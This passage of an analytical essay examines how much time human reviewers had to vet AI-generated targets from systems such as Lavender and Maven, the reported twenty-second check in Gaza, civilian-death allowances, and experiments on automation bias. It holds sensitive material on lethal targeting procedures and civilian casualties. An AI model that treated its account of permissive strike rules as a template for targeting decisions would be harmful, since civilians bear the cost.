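| Targets a day | One review per target | Two independent reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

Giving each of 5,000 targets two twelve-minute reviews would take 200 people. If the Army reached the 1,000 decisions an hour it hopes for, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds for each. These figures are generous because they allow no time for meals, briefings or loading video. The team size of 20 comes from an exercise, because there is no public count of the people who review Maven's output in a real operation.

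The time available for each target depends heavily on the number of reviewers. If 200 of the hundreds of people in Israel's directorate had each spent ten hours a day reviewing its 150 new targets, they would have had over thirteen person-hours for each one. But a source told +972 Magazine, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that "there is no time to delve deep into the target". Most of the directorate's staff presumably had other work, such as collecting data or updating old files, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many people were checking targets.

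Twenty reviewers could have spent twelve minutes on each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list and finished in 37 days. The length of the list alone therefore doesn't explain why one officer reported spending about twenty seconds on each target. Someone must also have wanted the names quickly or been unwilling to assign twenty people to review them.

### When targets arrive faster than people can review them

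Suppose a careful review takes 30 minutes. Twenty reviewers can then finish 400 in a 10-hour day. If 1,000 targets arrive each day, the backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 3,000 after five days. A target joining the back of the queue at that point would wait seven and a half days. Commanders can add staff, let the queue grow, drop some targets or shorten the review.

Keeping up would take 50 reviewers instead of 20, and an army can't train 30 more in the first week of a war. Israel's directorate had never rehearsed a war on this scale against Hamas, according to Ynetnews. Hiring more reviewers also offsets some of the savings that made the software attractive. *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, proposes increasing capacity more than tenfold "without requiring more human targeteers".

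A growing queue does little harm when the target is a tunnel, which will still be there next week, but a person's location may be useless within the hour. Reviewers also have to recheck files that have waited in the queue, which adds to their work.

Urgent cases can jump ahead, and each one takes reviewers away from the cases already waiting. There were many urgent cases in Gaza. In November 2023 the IDF said that its air force had struck around 5,000 targets in real time, the fastest about six minutes after detection, The Jerusalem Post reported. That was about a third of all the targets it had struck in Gaza by then. Some were plainly urgent, such as an anti-tank team preparing to fire on Israeli troops.

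Dropping targets is the simplest remedy. Staff can raise the threshold or consider only senior commanders. They will miss some real militants, but the law of armed conflict doesn't oblige an army to attack everything it finds, and by Kochavi's account Israel did not attack half of the directorate's new targets in 2021. Staff have little reason to drop targets if their superiors judge them by output. The source who had no time to delve deep also said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

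That leaves a shorter review, which is the easiest choice because nobody has to announce it. A tired analyst can make it alone, and it raises the day's total. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told NPR that reviewers have less room for judgement as the pace rises. Mimran thought that officers under pressure would be tempted to "flow with the machine". An American officer who used Maven described rapidly agreeing with its detections: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

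The pressure in Gaza may have come from commanders' demand for targets rather than the supply of recommendations. Earlier in 2023, the colonel in charge of Israel's target bank had told The Jerusalem Post that, thanks to AI, the IDF could for the first time assemble targets faster than it attacked them. But in the first month of the war, the IDF carried out strikes nearly three times as fast as it added new targets. Analysts in that position face commanders who have almost run out of targets and want more by that night. Adding reviewers helps here too, but letting the queue grow or dropping targets means telling a commander that some aircraft have nothing to attack.

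### How long Israel's military lawyers had

Christopher Elliott, the war crimes researcher who wrote the Opinio Juris post, applied similar arithmetic to legal review. Elliott started with the 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, an average of 36 an hour. Mimran had said that Israel's Southern Command would have at most about 50 lawyers on a rotating watch. Elliott assumed that some had not yet mobilised, others were busy with different work and the rest worked shifts, which left perhaps ten on targeting at any one time. Together, ten lawyers would have 600 minutes of working time each hour, or about 17 minutes per target. Elliott thought it implausible that so few people could sustain careful review at that pace, particularly in the days after October 7.

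The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With five lawyers instead of ten, the average is about 8 minutes per target. If half the targets had passed legal review before the war, the average for the others is 33 minutes. If the air force was counting from the morning of 7 October, the 3,600 strikes took closer to 120 hours than 100, and ten lawyers had 20 minutes for each.

Brian Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied that not every file needs a lawyer's review. Commanders and their staff train in the law of armed conflict, often under military lawyers, and can apply it themselves. Cox considered it good practice for a lawyer to review every file when there is time, but thought a large war may not leave enough. Cox also thought that skipping some reviews doesn't show that an army is permissive, and called the suggestion that Israeli lawyers had not reviewed targets adequately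 pure conjecture.

Elliott answered that Israel itself relies on legal review when it defends its air strikes as lawful. This seems right, and the point is stronger if Noah Sylvia is correct, in an account for RUSI, that Israeli military lawyers must sign off on every target. Cox's experience is another reason not to skip the lawyer. In thousands of reviews, Cox very often noticed problems that a non-specialist would have missed, and several times raising them prevented a strike that would have killed or injured civilians.

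The bigger weakness in Elliott's calculation is that it treats the rate of strikes as the rate of review. With several thousand targets already in the bank, lawyers could have reviewed most of the first 3,600 in peacetime, when there was no hurry. Elliott accepted that staff had probably validated some of them already, such as sites that Hamas had repeatedly used to launch rockets, but argued that each still needed a current estimate of civilian harm. The number of families sheltering in a building can change overnight, even though a lawyer's finding that it houses a Hamas office may hold for a year. The prepared files therefore reduced the work in October but didn't eliminate it, and there is no public record of how much checking remained or who did it.

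### What an average cannot show

Twenty reviewers could average twelve minutes per target across 1,000 targets by spending one minute on each of 900 and almost two hours on each of the other 100. That division of time could be sensible if the 900 were rocket launchers in open fields and the 100 were family homes. It could also mean that the reviewers spent their time on a few senior commanders and approved everyone else with little scrutiny.

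Averages over weeks also hide the worst days. A cell with enough staff to spend twelve minutes on each of 70 targets a day would have had about three minutes for each on the day the 18th Airborne Corps passed along 267.

The length of a review also doesn't show what the reviewer did in that time. A reviewer can spend twelve minutes confirming that the name and coordinates match those on the previous screen, and never open an intercept. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that outsiders would need the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many separate sources it uses to corroborate each target to judge whether American forces vet their targets properly.

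## The twenty-second check reported in Gaza and the Israeli military's answer

In Abraham's article, the twenty-second figure comes from B., an Israeli officer whom the army called up right after October 7 and who served in a target operation room. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," B. said, adding that this meant dozens of targets a day.

B.'s words "at this stage" refer to one step in reviewing one kind of target, suspected junior militants whom Lavender had flagged and whom the army meant to bomb at home. The officer checked that the target was a man, which B. said was quick to tell from a voice. If he was, the army had permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The article's opening summary less precisely describes the officer spending about 20 seconds on each target "before authorizing a bombing", which makes the 20 seconds sound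 like the whole review.

According to Abraham's sources, the army assumed that Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so if a target was a woman, the software had probably made a mistake. B. said officers checked more than the target's sex at first, but stopped once they saw the system was right most of the time. After that, the sources said, the protocol required no other human check of a junior suspect's identity. Officers did not have to find out why Lavender had flagged him or look at the raw intelligence.

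The two outlets that published these interviews disagree about who said what. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) attributes the twenty-second remark to one Lavender user and the remark about the machine's coldness to another, while Abraham attributes both to B. In either version, only one officer gave the 20-second figure.

### What a male voice can rule out

If "dozens" means sixty, checks of 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes in total. B. could have spent five minutes on each target and finished in five hours, so the number of checks does not explain why they were so short.

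The protocol is a simpler explanation for the 20-second checks than any other work B. may have had or the pressure from superiors for more targets. It required an officer to establish that the target was a man. Twenty seconds is enough for that, and B. would have learned nothing more from an hour per target under the same instruction.

A check that the target is male catches only the errors in which a woman was flagged. If the system flags 1,000 people and the 10 percent error rate from the army's own sample holds, 100 of them were flagged by mistake. If 20 of those 100 are women, the check removes them and leaves the other 80 on the list with the 900 real militants. The share of militants on the list rises from 90 percent to just under 92 percent.

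The figure of 20 women is invented. If Lavender's mistakes were spread evenly across the population, about half the people wrongly marked would be women, and the check would raise precision to nearly 95 percent. But the mistakes officers described were not spread evenly. In the phone mix-ups that B. blamed for most of them, the new user was usually another man, who would pass the check. Police officers and civil defence workers are presumably mostly men too. The check does catch the mistake when a militant has given his phone to his wife, which another source said also happened.

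Officers could have learned much more from the same phone calls. Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024) that Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to calls to check whether they had found a wanted militant. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his part in Hamas's military wing. This takes longer than 20 seconds, and it would rule out many of the sons and brothers mistaken for militants.

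### The allowance for civilian deaths

The collateral damage estimate came after the check on the target's sex and concerned only the other people in the building. How much it protected them depended on how many civilian deaths the army would accept.

One of Abraham's sources said officers could kill up to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then dropped to five, then rose again. When it was five, B. said, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because a strike on a home with a whole family inside would exceed the limit. A., another officer from a target operation room, said the limit was 20 for most of A.'s service and officers needed no special permission to go up to it.

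Kingsley and the other New York Times reporters found the order behind these figures. The military leadership issued it at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Israeli forces were still fighting Hamas inside Israel. Israeli protocols have four levels of risk, which allow for no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to twenty. The order made the highest level the standard, authorized mid-ranking officers to use it, and extended the targets to the lowest-ranking fighters. B.'s figure of 15 does not match any of the four levels, so B. may have misremembered or followed a local rule. The order is better evidence than anyone's memory of it, because the reporters reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their contents.

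This was a large change from earlier wars in Gaza, when officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, but only rarely ten or more. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. American forces fighting Islamic State were also stricter. +972 Magazine quotes General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, as saying that the accepted number of civilian deaths for a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

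A numerical limit is not unlawful in itself, and RUSI notes that the United States used one in Iraq and Afghanistan. Brian Cox, the former American military lawyer who commented on the Opinio Juris post, described the formal collateral damage method as mainly a standard way of deciding which commander has the authority to approve a strike. On this reading, the order of 7 October let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that might kill 20 civilians, but still required them to judge in each case whether the deaths would be proportionate.

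Abraham's sources said that nobody made that further judgement for junior militants. They said the same limits applied to every suspect, regardless of rank or age. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist," A. said. Sarah Harrison, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that an army can't set a limit for a whole category of targets and call every strike within that limit lawful.

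The estimates were often crude. Seventeen soldiers and officials gave Kingsley's team several reasons to doubt their accuracy, six months after RUSI in 2024 had seen none, given how much intelligence Israel had. Officers routinely assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as they had left the surrounding area, and they judged that rate from how many phones were still in use there. A soldier told the Washington Post that his unit used a traffic-light version of this method for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. If the software put a building's occupancy at 25 percent or less, it showed green, and the case could go to a commander. The method missed phones that had run out of power and children who had no phone.

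On 16 November 2023 the army bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If a quarter of the neighbourhood's residents had stayed, the method would have predicted four people in the house. But relatives had moved in for shelter. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people inside, and at least 42 of them died.

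### What the IDF says its rules require

The IDF answered the officers' claims in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, and at greater length on its page about data technologies. The IDF says its rules require an intelligence analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition of a military target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's finding before the target reaches the commander, who must have each strike assessed separately.

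Under these rules, the check that B. described would not have been enough. A male voice doesn't show that the speaker belongs to Hamas's military wing or takes part in the fighting. An officer who added a voice check to Lavender's listing could technically have met the IDF's rule against relying on Lavender alone, but could not honestly have called the result an independent examination.

Most of the IDF's answer concerns what its procedures require, permit or forbid. This is relevant evidence, because an army with written rules has a standard against which to discipline people, and the IDF says it trains its intelligence staff in these rules. But in both documents, even after updating the page in October 2026, the IDF doesn't say how long reviews took or how many targets its intelligence officers or commanders rejected. Christopher Elliott pointed out in the Opinio Juris post that the IDF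 does not explicitly deny the twenty-second check.

The Israeli military has changed part of its answer. In 2024 it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database". In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), it said that Lavender draws on a defined set of sources and "creates a recommendation for who the intelligence officer should look into". It called Lavender a rules-based machine and said it had never heard of a Lavender target that lacked human approval. This is closer to the account of the officers, who also said that a human approved the targets but complained about how little that person did first.

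Elliott thought the accounts differed because the IDF had described how it designed the tools and the process, while the officers had described how people used them during the war. Before October 7, Elliott suggested, the tools helped analysts find things worth investigating, but in the rush and anger that followed, they became a way to validate targets. This explanation fits most of the evidence, including B.'s remark that officers checked more at first, but it is still a hypothesis. It also depends partly on unnamed sources, which Cox thought too weak a basis for accusing an army of mass crimes.

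The obvious reason for anonymity here is that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Cox's objection is still strong against a detail like the 20 seconds, which depends entirely on B, but weaker against the civilian-death allowances, because there are written orders for them.

### Whether a second review followed

The best defence of the twenty-second check is that it was meant only as a first step before the real review. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, called it "very preliminary". They wrote that the suggestion then goes to a target room, where legal and operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review it and sometimes reject it. If that happened every time, spending only 20 seconds on the first check would be harmless.

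Mimran and Dahan know the Israeli system well, but they support this part of their answer mainly with the IDF's formal position. They don't say how often a target room rejected a junior suspect or what its staff examined. They say the reported check is alarming if the report is accurate, and they recommend a separate approval and a further examination in the target room "without exceptions".

A. and B. both worked in what Abraham calls a target operation room. This is probably close to the room Mimran and Dahan have in mind, though it may not be exactly the same. If it is the same, two of the witnesses served where the second review was supposed to happen, and neither described officers there investigating whether a junior suspect was a militant. B. said only the collateral damage check remained.

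Elliott also questioned how separate the later steps were. Mimran and Dahan describe another Israeli tool, Fire Factory, which calculates how much ammunition a strike needs and proposes a schedule. They say it combines target development with the choice of weapons. Elliott called this the loss of an important barrier between the intelligence staff who identify targets and the operations staff who plan strikes. Cox replied that no such barrier exists, and that the two groups work side by side for good reason. The important point, in Cox's view, is that neither group approves its own targets. Cox seems right that working side by side does no harm in itself, but it doesn't help a wrongly identified suspect unless someone in the room rechecks who he is.

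Later reporting makes it unlikely that every target received a second review of identity. The Washington Post's sources said that before the war, a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the target bank. One person thought it "okay, because it's war" that the army then halved the intelligence work on Lavender's suspects, but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work". Another person told the Post that at certain times the army required no corroboration except that the target was male. This account comes closest to independently supporting B.'s description of the check, though the person did not say how long the check took.

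Three officers told Kingsley's team that in some units a Lavender listing was enough to confirm a man as a militant. The Israeli military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Both accounts could be true, since units may violate policy. Records of superiors overruling such analysts would support the military's answer, but it has not published any.

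The same investigations contain evidence that many reviews were longer. According to the Washington Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the army's "target factory" around the clock early in the war, and they took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender, compared with B.'s twenty seconds. Some soldiers also used facial recognition to compare photographs of people inside a home with pictures of known Hamas members. This is a much better test of who is there than hearing a male voice, although some soldiers worried that it couldn't show whether a person was still active in the group.

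At least eight officers told Kingsley's team that verification varied from unit to unit, and RUSI also believed that Israeli procedures differed between sectors and commanders. So neither B.'s 20 seconds nor the five-hour reviews can be assumed to apply to other units. An elite unit looking for a few Hamas leaders had time to investigate each one, while intelligence staff in the infantry divisions had a far longer list and very little time. Five officers said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets a day.

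### How strong the evidence is for each claim

Repetition has made the twenty-second figure look better supported than it is. In 2025, The National listed a "20-second decision review" among its findings, but the only person it quoted on the subject was Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who said "I've heard" that operators took about that long. Amaral was probably repeating the 2024 report.

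Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reports that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel speak in a documentary called *NAZA* about automated software and civilian deaths that the army authorised in advance. The headline makes the site's sympathies clear. The documentary has four times as many witnesses as Abraham interviewed, but some may be the same people, and testimony about the software doesn't necessarily confirm how long a check took.

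The table grades the main claims. "Several" means that more than one person gave the account, though not necessarily independently.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts use Lavender and the Gospel in looking for targets | Acknowledged | IDF |
| Israel changed its rules of engagement after 7 October | Acknowledged | The military's reply to Kingsley |
| Officers could risk up to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant | Attested by several, with a written order | Kingsley; Abraham's sources |
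| Officers applied the limit without weighing each strike | Attested by several; denied | Abraham's sources; IDF |
| In some units a Lavender listing was enough to confirm a militant | Attested by several; denied as policy | Three officers in Kingsley; Abraham's sources |
| At times the only check on identity was that the target was male | Attested by several; contrary to the IDF's rules | Abraham's sources; one person in The Washington Post |
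| The check took about 20 seconds and could rest on a voice | Attested by one; not explicitly denied | B. |
| Checks this short were normal across the army | Inferred, and doubtful | Other reviews took from three minutes to five hours |
| Lawyers did not examine every strike closely | Inferred | Strike rates, in RUSI and Opinio Juris |
| The tools select targets with no human involved | Denied | IDF; B. and others describe at least a brief human check |

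In its strongest denial, in the last row, the IDF rejects a claim that Abraham's officers did not quite make. B. came closest, saying that officers "didn't go through them one by one" and that a marked man became a target as soon as he was at home. Even then, a tracking system sent an alert to an officer, who marked the house for bombing.

Some of these grades could change quickly if Israel released its records. RUSI concluded that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The military told Kingsley's team in 2024 that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. The panel could presumably request the files and see who had opened them.

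### Whether permissive orders explain the deaths better

Even if B.'s account is entirely correct, it may explain only a small part of the death toll. The orders that let officers kill up to 20 civilians along with a junior militant would have led to many deaths even if Lavender had made no mistakes.

Suppose the army bombs the homes of 1,000 flagged men, 100 of whom are not militants, and each strike also kills five civilians in the house. The strikes kill 5,000 bystanders and the 100 mistaken targets, or 5,100 civilians in all. A perfect identity check would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 600 of these civilians, about 12 percent. A ban on strikes that endanger bystanders would save 5,000 if the estimates of bystander deaths were accurate, even with the twenty-second check unchanged.

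In general, the share of civilian deaths that a perfect identity check would prevent is:

share prevented = *e* × (1 + *k*) ÷ (*e* + *k*)

Here *e* is the share of targets who are not militants, and *k* is the average number of bystanders each strike kills. When *k* is large, the result is only slightly higher than *e*. If the error rate were 30 percent instead of 10, a perfect check would prevent about 34 percent of the deaths in the example. That would save many lives, but most of the dead would still be bystanders.

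Several of the deadliest known strikes fit this explanation, and the twenty-second check had nothing to do with them. On 10 October 2023 an Israeli jet bombed the house where Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, was visiting relatives. Israel had identified him correctly. When it bombed his home in 2014, it warned the neighbours and everybody escaped. In 2023 it gave no warning, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his family, including a two-month-old baby. Later that month a strike on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari killed at least 125 other people, according to the monitoring group Airwars. Israeli officers told Kingsley's team that strikes endangering more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or sometimes political leaders.

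+972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* describes a similar pattern in attacks on commanders hiding underground. The army accepted hundreds of civilian deaths, and because it often didn't know exactly where in a tunnel a commander was, it bombed a wide area around him. In at least three major strikes, the bombs killed scores of civilians and missed the target.

Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive ones, and accepted that this would bring down the whole house. The IDF replied that such bombs are standard weapons and that most of its munitions were precision-guided. But a large enough guided bomb still harms the neighbours. According to Kingsley's team, bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds made up 90 percent of the munitions that Israel dropped in the first two weeks.

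The timing also points towards the orders. The army raised the civilian limit within hours of the Hamas attack but approved the sweeping use of Lavender only about two weeks later. One of Abraham's sources, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, most of that bombing was over before the twenty-second check could have become routine. But another source remembered that the army began by tracking several thousand people, such as members of Hamas's special forces, and then, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza a few weeks later, added everyone Lavender had marked. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the check could have preceded thousands of strikes or relatively few, depending on which is closer to the truth.

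The fast check may have done more harm by allowing more strikes than by letting mistakes through. In the example, halving the number of strikes would save 2,550 civilians, over four times as many as a perfect identity check would. Once the prepared targets ran low, the army could keep up the pace only by finding new ones quickly. Even with a permissive limit on civilian deaths, it needed an address for each strike. If every junior suspect had needed the lengthy investigation that a senior commander once received, the army would have had to assign far more analysts or bomb fewer homes.

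Commanders chose both the orders and the short check. They decided that the lowest-ranking fighter was worth bombing at home and that up to 20 other people could die with him, and some accepted a male voice as confirmation. RUSI similarly blamed the failures "solely on human choices". On the available evidence, the orders explain more of the deaths in each strike, while the software and the quick approvals help explain how the army found so many homes to bomb.

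Later events don't separate the effects of the two causes. On 5 November 2023 the military leadership began requiring special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to troops. By late January officers needed special permission for nearly all such strikes. The killing slowed. Gaza's health ministry reported more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months and about 30,000 over the following year. But by then Israel was also conserving ammunition and was under American pressure. Most of Gaza's homes had been damaged or destroyed, and so many families had fled that the army could no longer tell from a man's registered address where he slept.

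## Whether people catch a machine's errors when time is short

The protocol B. followed in Gaza reportedly required checking only whether a junior suspect was a man, so B.'s experience doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would catch by looking for them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation, not from automation bias in the person at the screen. Researchers can test individuals separately by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how often they accept it.

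Cummings cites a 1999 experiment in which people watched gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect automated directives, even though they could have checked other information that contradicted the directives. Cummings thought the problem was worst when people face complicated decisions under time pressure.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran an experiment that more closely resembled a strike. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

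Participants in both experiments heard beforehand that the robot could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and the 423 American adults in the second, online experiment did so 67 percent of the time. The students' first answers were right 72 percent of the time, but their accuracy after a disagreement was 54 percent. In the online group, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

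"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for some of this behavior. Participants who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, and they never learned whether its earlier advice had been right. Someone with a hazy memory has good reason to listen to a partner who may have seen more clearly. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. Because participants had unlimited time to decide, it provides little evidence about how people decide in a hurry.

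### Less time

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, varied the time available for a military planning task. Sixteen people, mostly from MIT, matched Tomahawk missiles to missions. They had five minutes in one run, while in the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes and left them ninety seconds to replan. Under the time pressure, the odds that they would use an automated planner doubled, and their performance did not fall significantly. But the planner's suggestions always met the hard rules about which missile suited which mission, so the experiment shows only that hurried people use more automated help, which may be sensible, and not whether they miss serious errors.

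A face-matching experiment did include machine errors, and its task resembles the photograph comparisons that some Israeli soldiers reportedly made. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of faces, for two, five or ten seconds a pair. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether the two photographs showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again with no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

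Participants changed their answer on 17.7 percent of trials when they had two seconds to look, and on 14.8 percent when they had ten. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44 percent with two seconds, 45 percent with five and 31 percent with ten. The larger falls at the shorter times may reflect haste, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition, too few to settle the question.

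Even with ten seconds, people struggled to tell good advice from bad. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that participants who disagreed with the system switched to its answer about half the time when it was right and about 40 percent of the time when it was wrong. They couldn't look at the faces again, so they had little to go on except how sure they felt. When the system was wrong, they switched 33 percent of the time if their first answer was a guess, but only 7 percent of the time if they had been definite.

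In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4 percent under low time pressure to 83.7 percent under high time pressure, mostly because hurried screeners missed more items. Across both conditions, people were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3 percent) than without one (88.3 percent). These overall scores don't isolate the cases in which the aid was wrong.

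*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, then received an opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People switched three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave less time. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the effect of time alone can't be isolated. The switching rate also doesn't measure missed errors, because a switch could correct a wrong answer.

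Time pressure therefore seems to make people rely more on automation, but these studies don't show that it makes them accept more errors. Two of them used military tasks, but neither isolated the effect of time pressure on whether people accepted a wrong target.

### More cases in a row

None of these experiments compared a short queue with a long one. Participants handled ten aircraft, twelve drone targets or 78 pairs of faces in a single session, whereas B. described handling dozens of targets a day.

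People probably get better at these tasks with practice and worse as they tire. The missile planners did better in whichever scenario came second. Hua and colleagues cite research in which people match faces less accurately the longer they do it.

A long run of correct recommendations may be more dangerous than tiredness. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That fits B.'s account of officers who dropped their other checks as they came to trust Lavender.

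A more accurate tool can lead to fewer uncaught errors even if reviewers check its recommendations less carefully. Suppose a reviewer handles sixty recommendations a day. If one in ten is wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, three a day get through. If one in a hundred is wrong and the reviewer has stopped checking altogether, about three get through every five days.

### Confidence scores and explanations

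*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) is the most careful test of a displayed confidence score. In the study, 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. About half of the students also saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that "highly" meant a 90 percent chance of being right and "somewhat" meant 60 percent, and these figures were accurate.

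Students who saw the labels rejected 72 percent of the wrong recommendations, and those who didn't rejected 73 percent. The labels did affect where students looked for mistakes. Students who saw them rejected 74 percent of the wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" but only 64 percent of those marked "highly confident".

That is a reasonable way to use limited attention when the labels are accurate, since four-fifths of the errors were in the lower group. But anyone whom a targeting tool wrongly gives a high score is worse off, because the reviewer will probably look at that case less closely. And if the scores aren't calibrated, reviewers may concentrate on the wrong cases.

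Pilots benefited more from confidence information in an earlier study of aircraft icing, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe. Those who saw how confident the aid was in each case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But a common strategy was to disagree with the aid whenever its confidence was low, which meant rejecting some correct advice.

Explanations had a similar weakness. In half of the vehicle missions, the students saw how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had considered. They accepted 91 percent of the correct recommendations, compared with 86 percent with the simpler display, and decided about a second faster. But they rejected only 73 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 72 percent, even though the software's mistake was visible as a missing symbol or a wrong number. In another experiment that the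 paper cites, fuller explanations made people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect.

Choosing a vehicle is a different task from identifying a target, and none of the targeting experiments here varied a confidence score from case to case. Horowitz and Kahn came closest by telling people either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was human or AI.

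### What a quick check can achieve

The vehicle experiment also offers some support for fast review. Students given the fuller explanations took about 11 seconds to make a correct decision, and their acceptance and rejection rates imply that they chose the right vehicle in about 86 percent of missions. The software alone was right in 75 percent, and students working unaided in training were right in about 83 percent. However, the unaided figure comes from twenty practice missions, and the students may have improved afterwards.

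A reviewer's effect on a target list depends on how many correct and wrong recommendations they accept:

precision after review = *p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *w*)

*p* is the precision of the list before review, *a* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and *w* is the share of wrong ones the reviewer accepts. If 900 of 1,000 flagged people are militants, a reviewer who performed like these students, accepting 91 percent of the correct names and 27 percent of the wrong ones, would approve 819 militants and 27 people flagged by mistake. Precision would rise from 90 to about 97 percent, compared with just under 92 percent after the check for a male voice in the earlier example.

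The students' rates are unlikely to carry over to a real target list. The students knew that the software was often wrong, and they learned the right answer after every mission. More importantly, everything they needed to find a mistake was on the screen. Eleven seconds can be enough to compare a few numbers, but officers doing B.'s check had no such numbers to compare.

### When people reject good advice

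People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In the face-matching experiment, the system alone was right 92.3 percent of the time, but people who used it were right only 79 percent of the time because they missed some of its errors and overturned many of its correct verdicts.

An accuracy score treats approving a civilian and rejecting a militant as equal mistakes, but in targeting they are not equal. A reviewer who rejects ten militants and one civilian scores lower than one who approves all eleven, yet may have saved a family. The militants' cases can go back to an analyst for more work. An army that is short of targets will still see those ten rejections as a serious setback, and it will be right if the militants are about to attack.

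Hua and colleagues point to a better arrangement, in which people and algorithms judge separately and a statistical rule combines their answers. This can beat either alone, because each may catch mistakes that the other makes. A target-recommendation tool undermines that independence because the reviewer sees the machine's answer first. In the drone and face-matching experiments, people answered before seeing the advice and still often changed their answers to match it. A reviewer who starts from the recommendation has no earlier answer to defend. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that the recommendation then acts as an anchor, especially when superiors set the pace. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

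The best-known military example of people ignoring a machine is from 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Cummings blames the display, which didn't show how fast a target's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out in the middle of a fight. They believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. If Cummings is right, the crew's mistake had more to do with a confusing screen than with distrust of computers.

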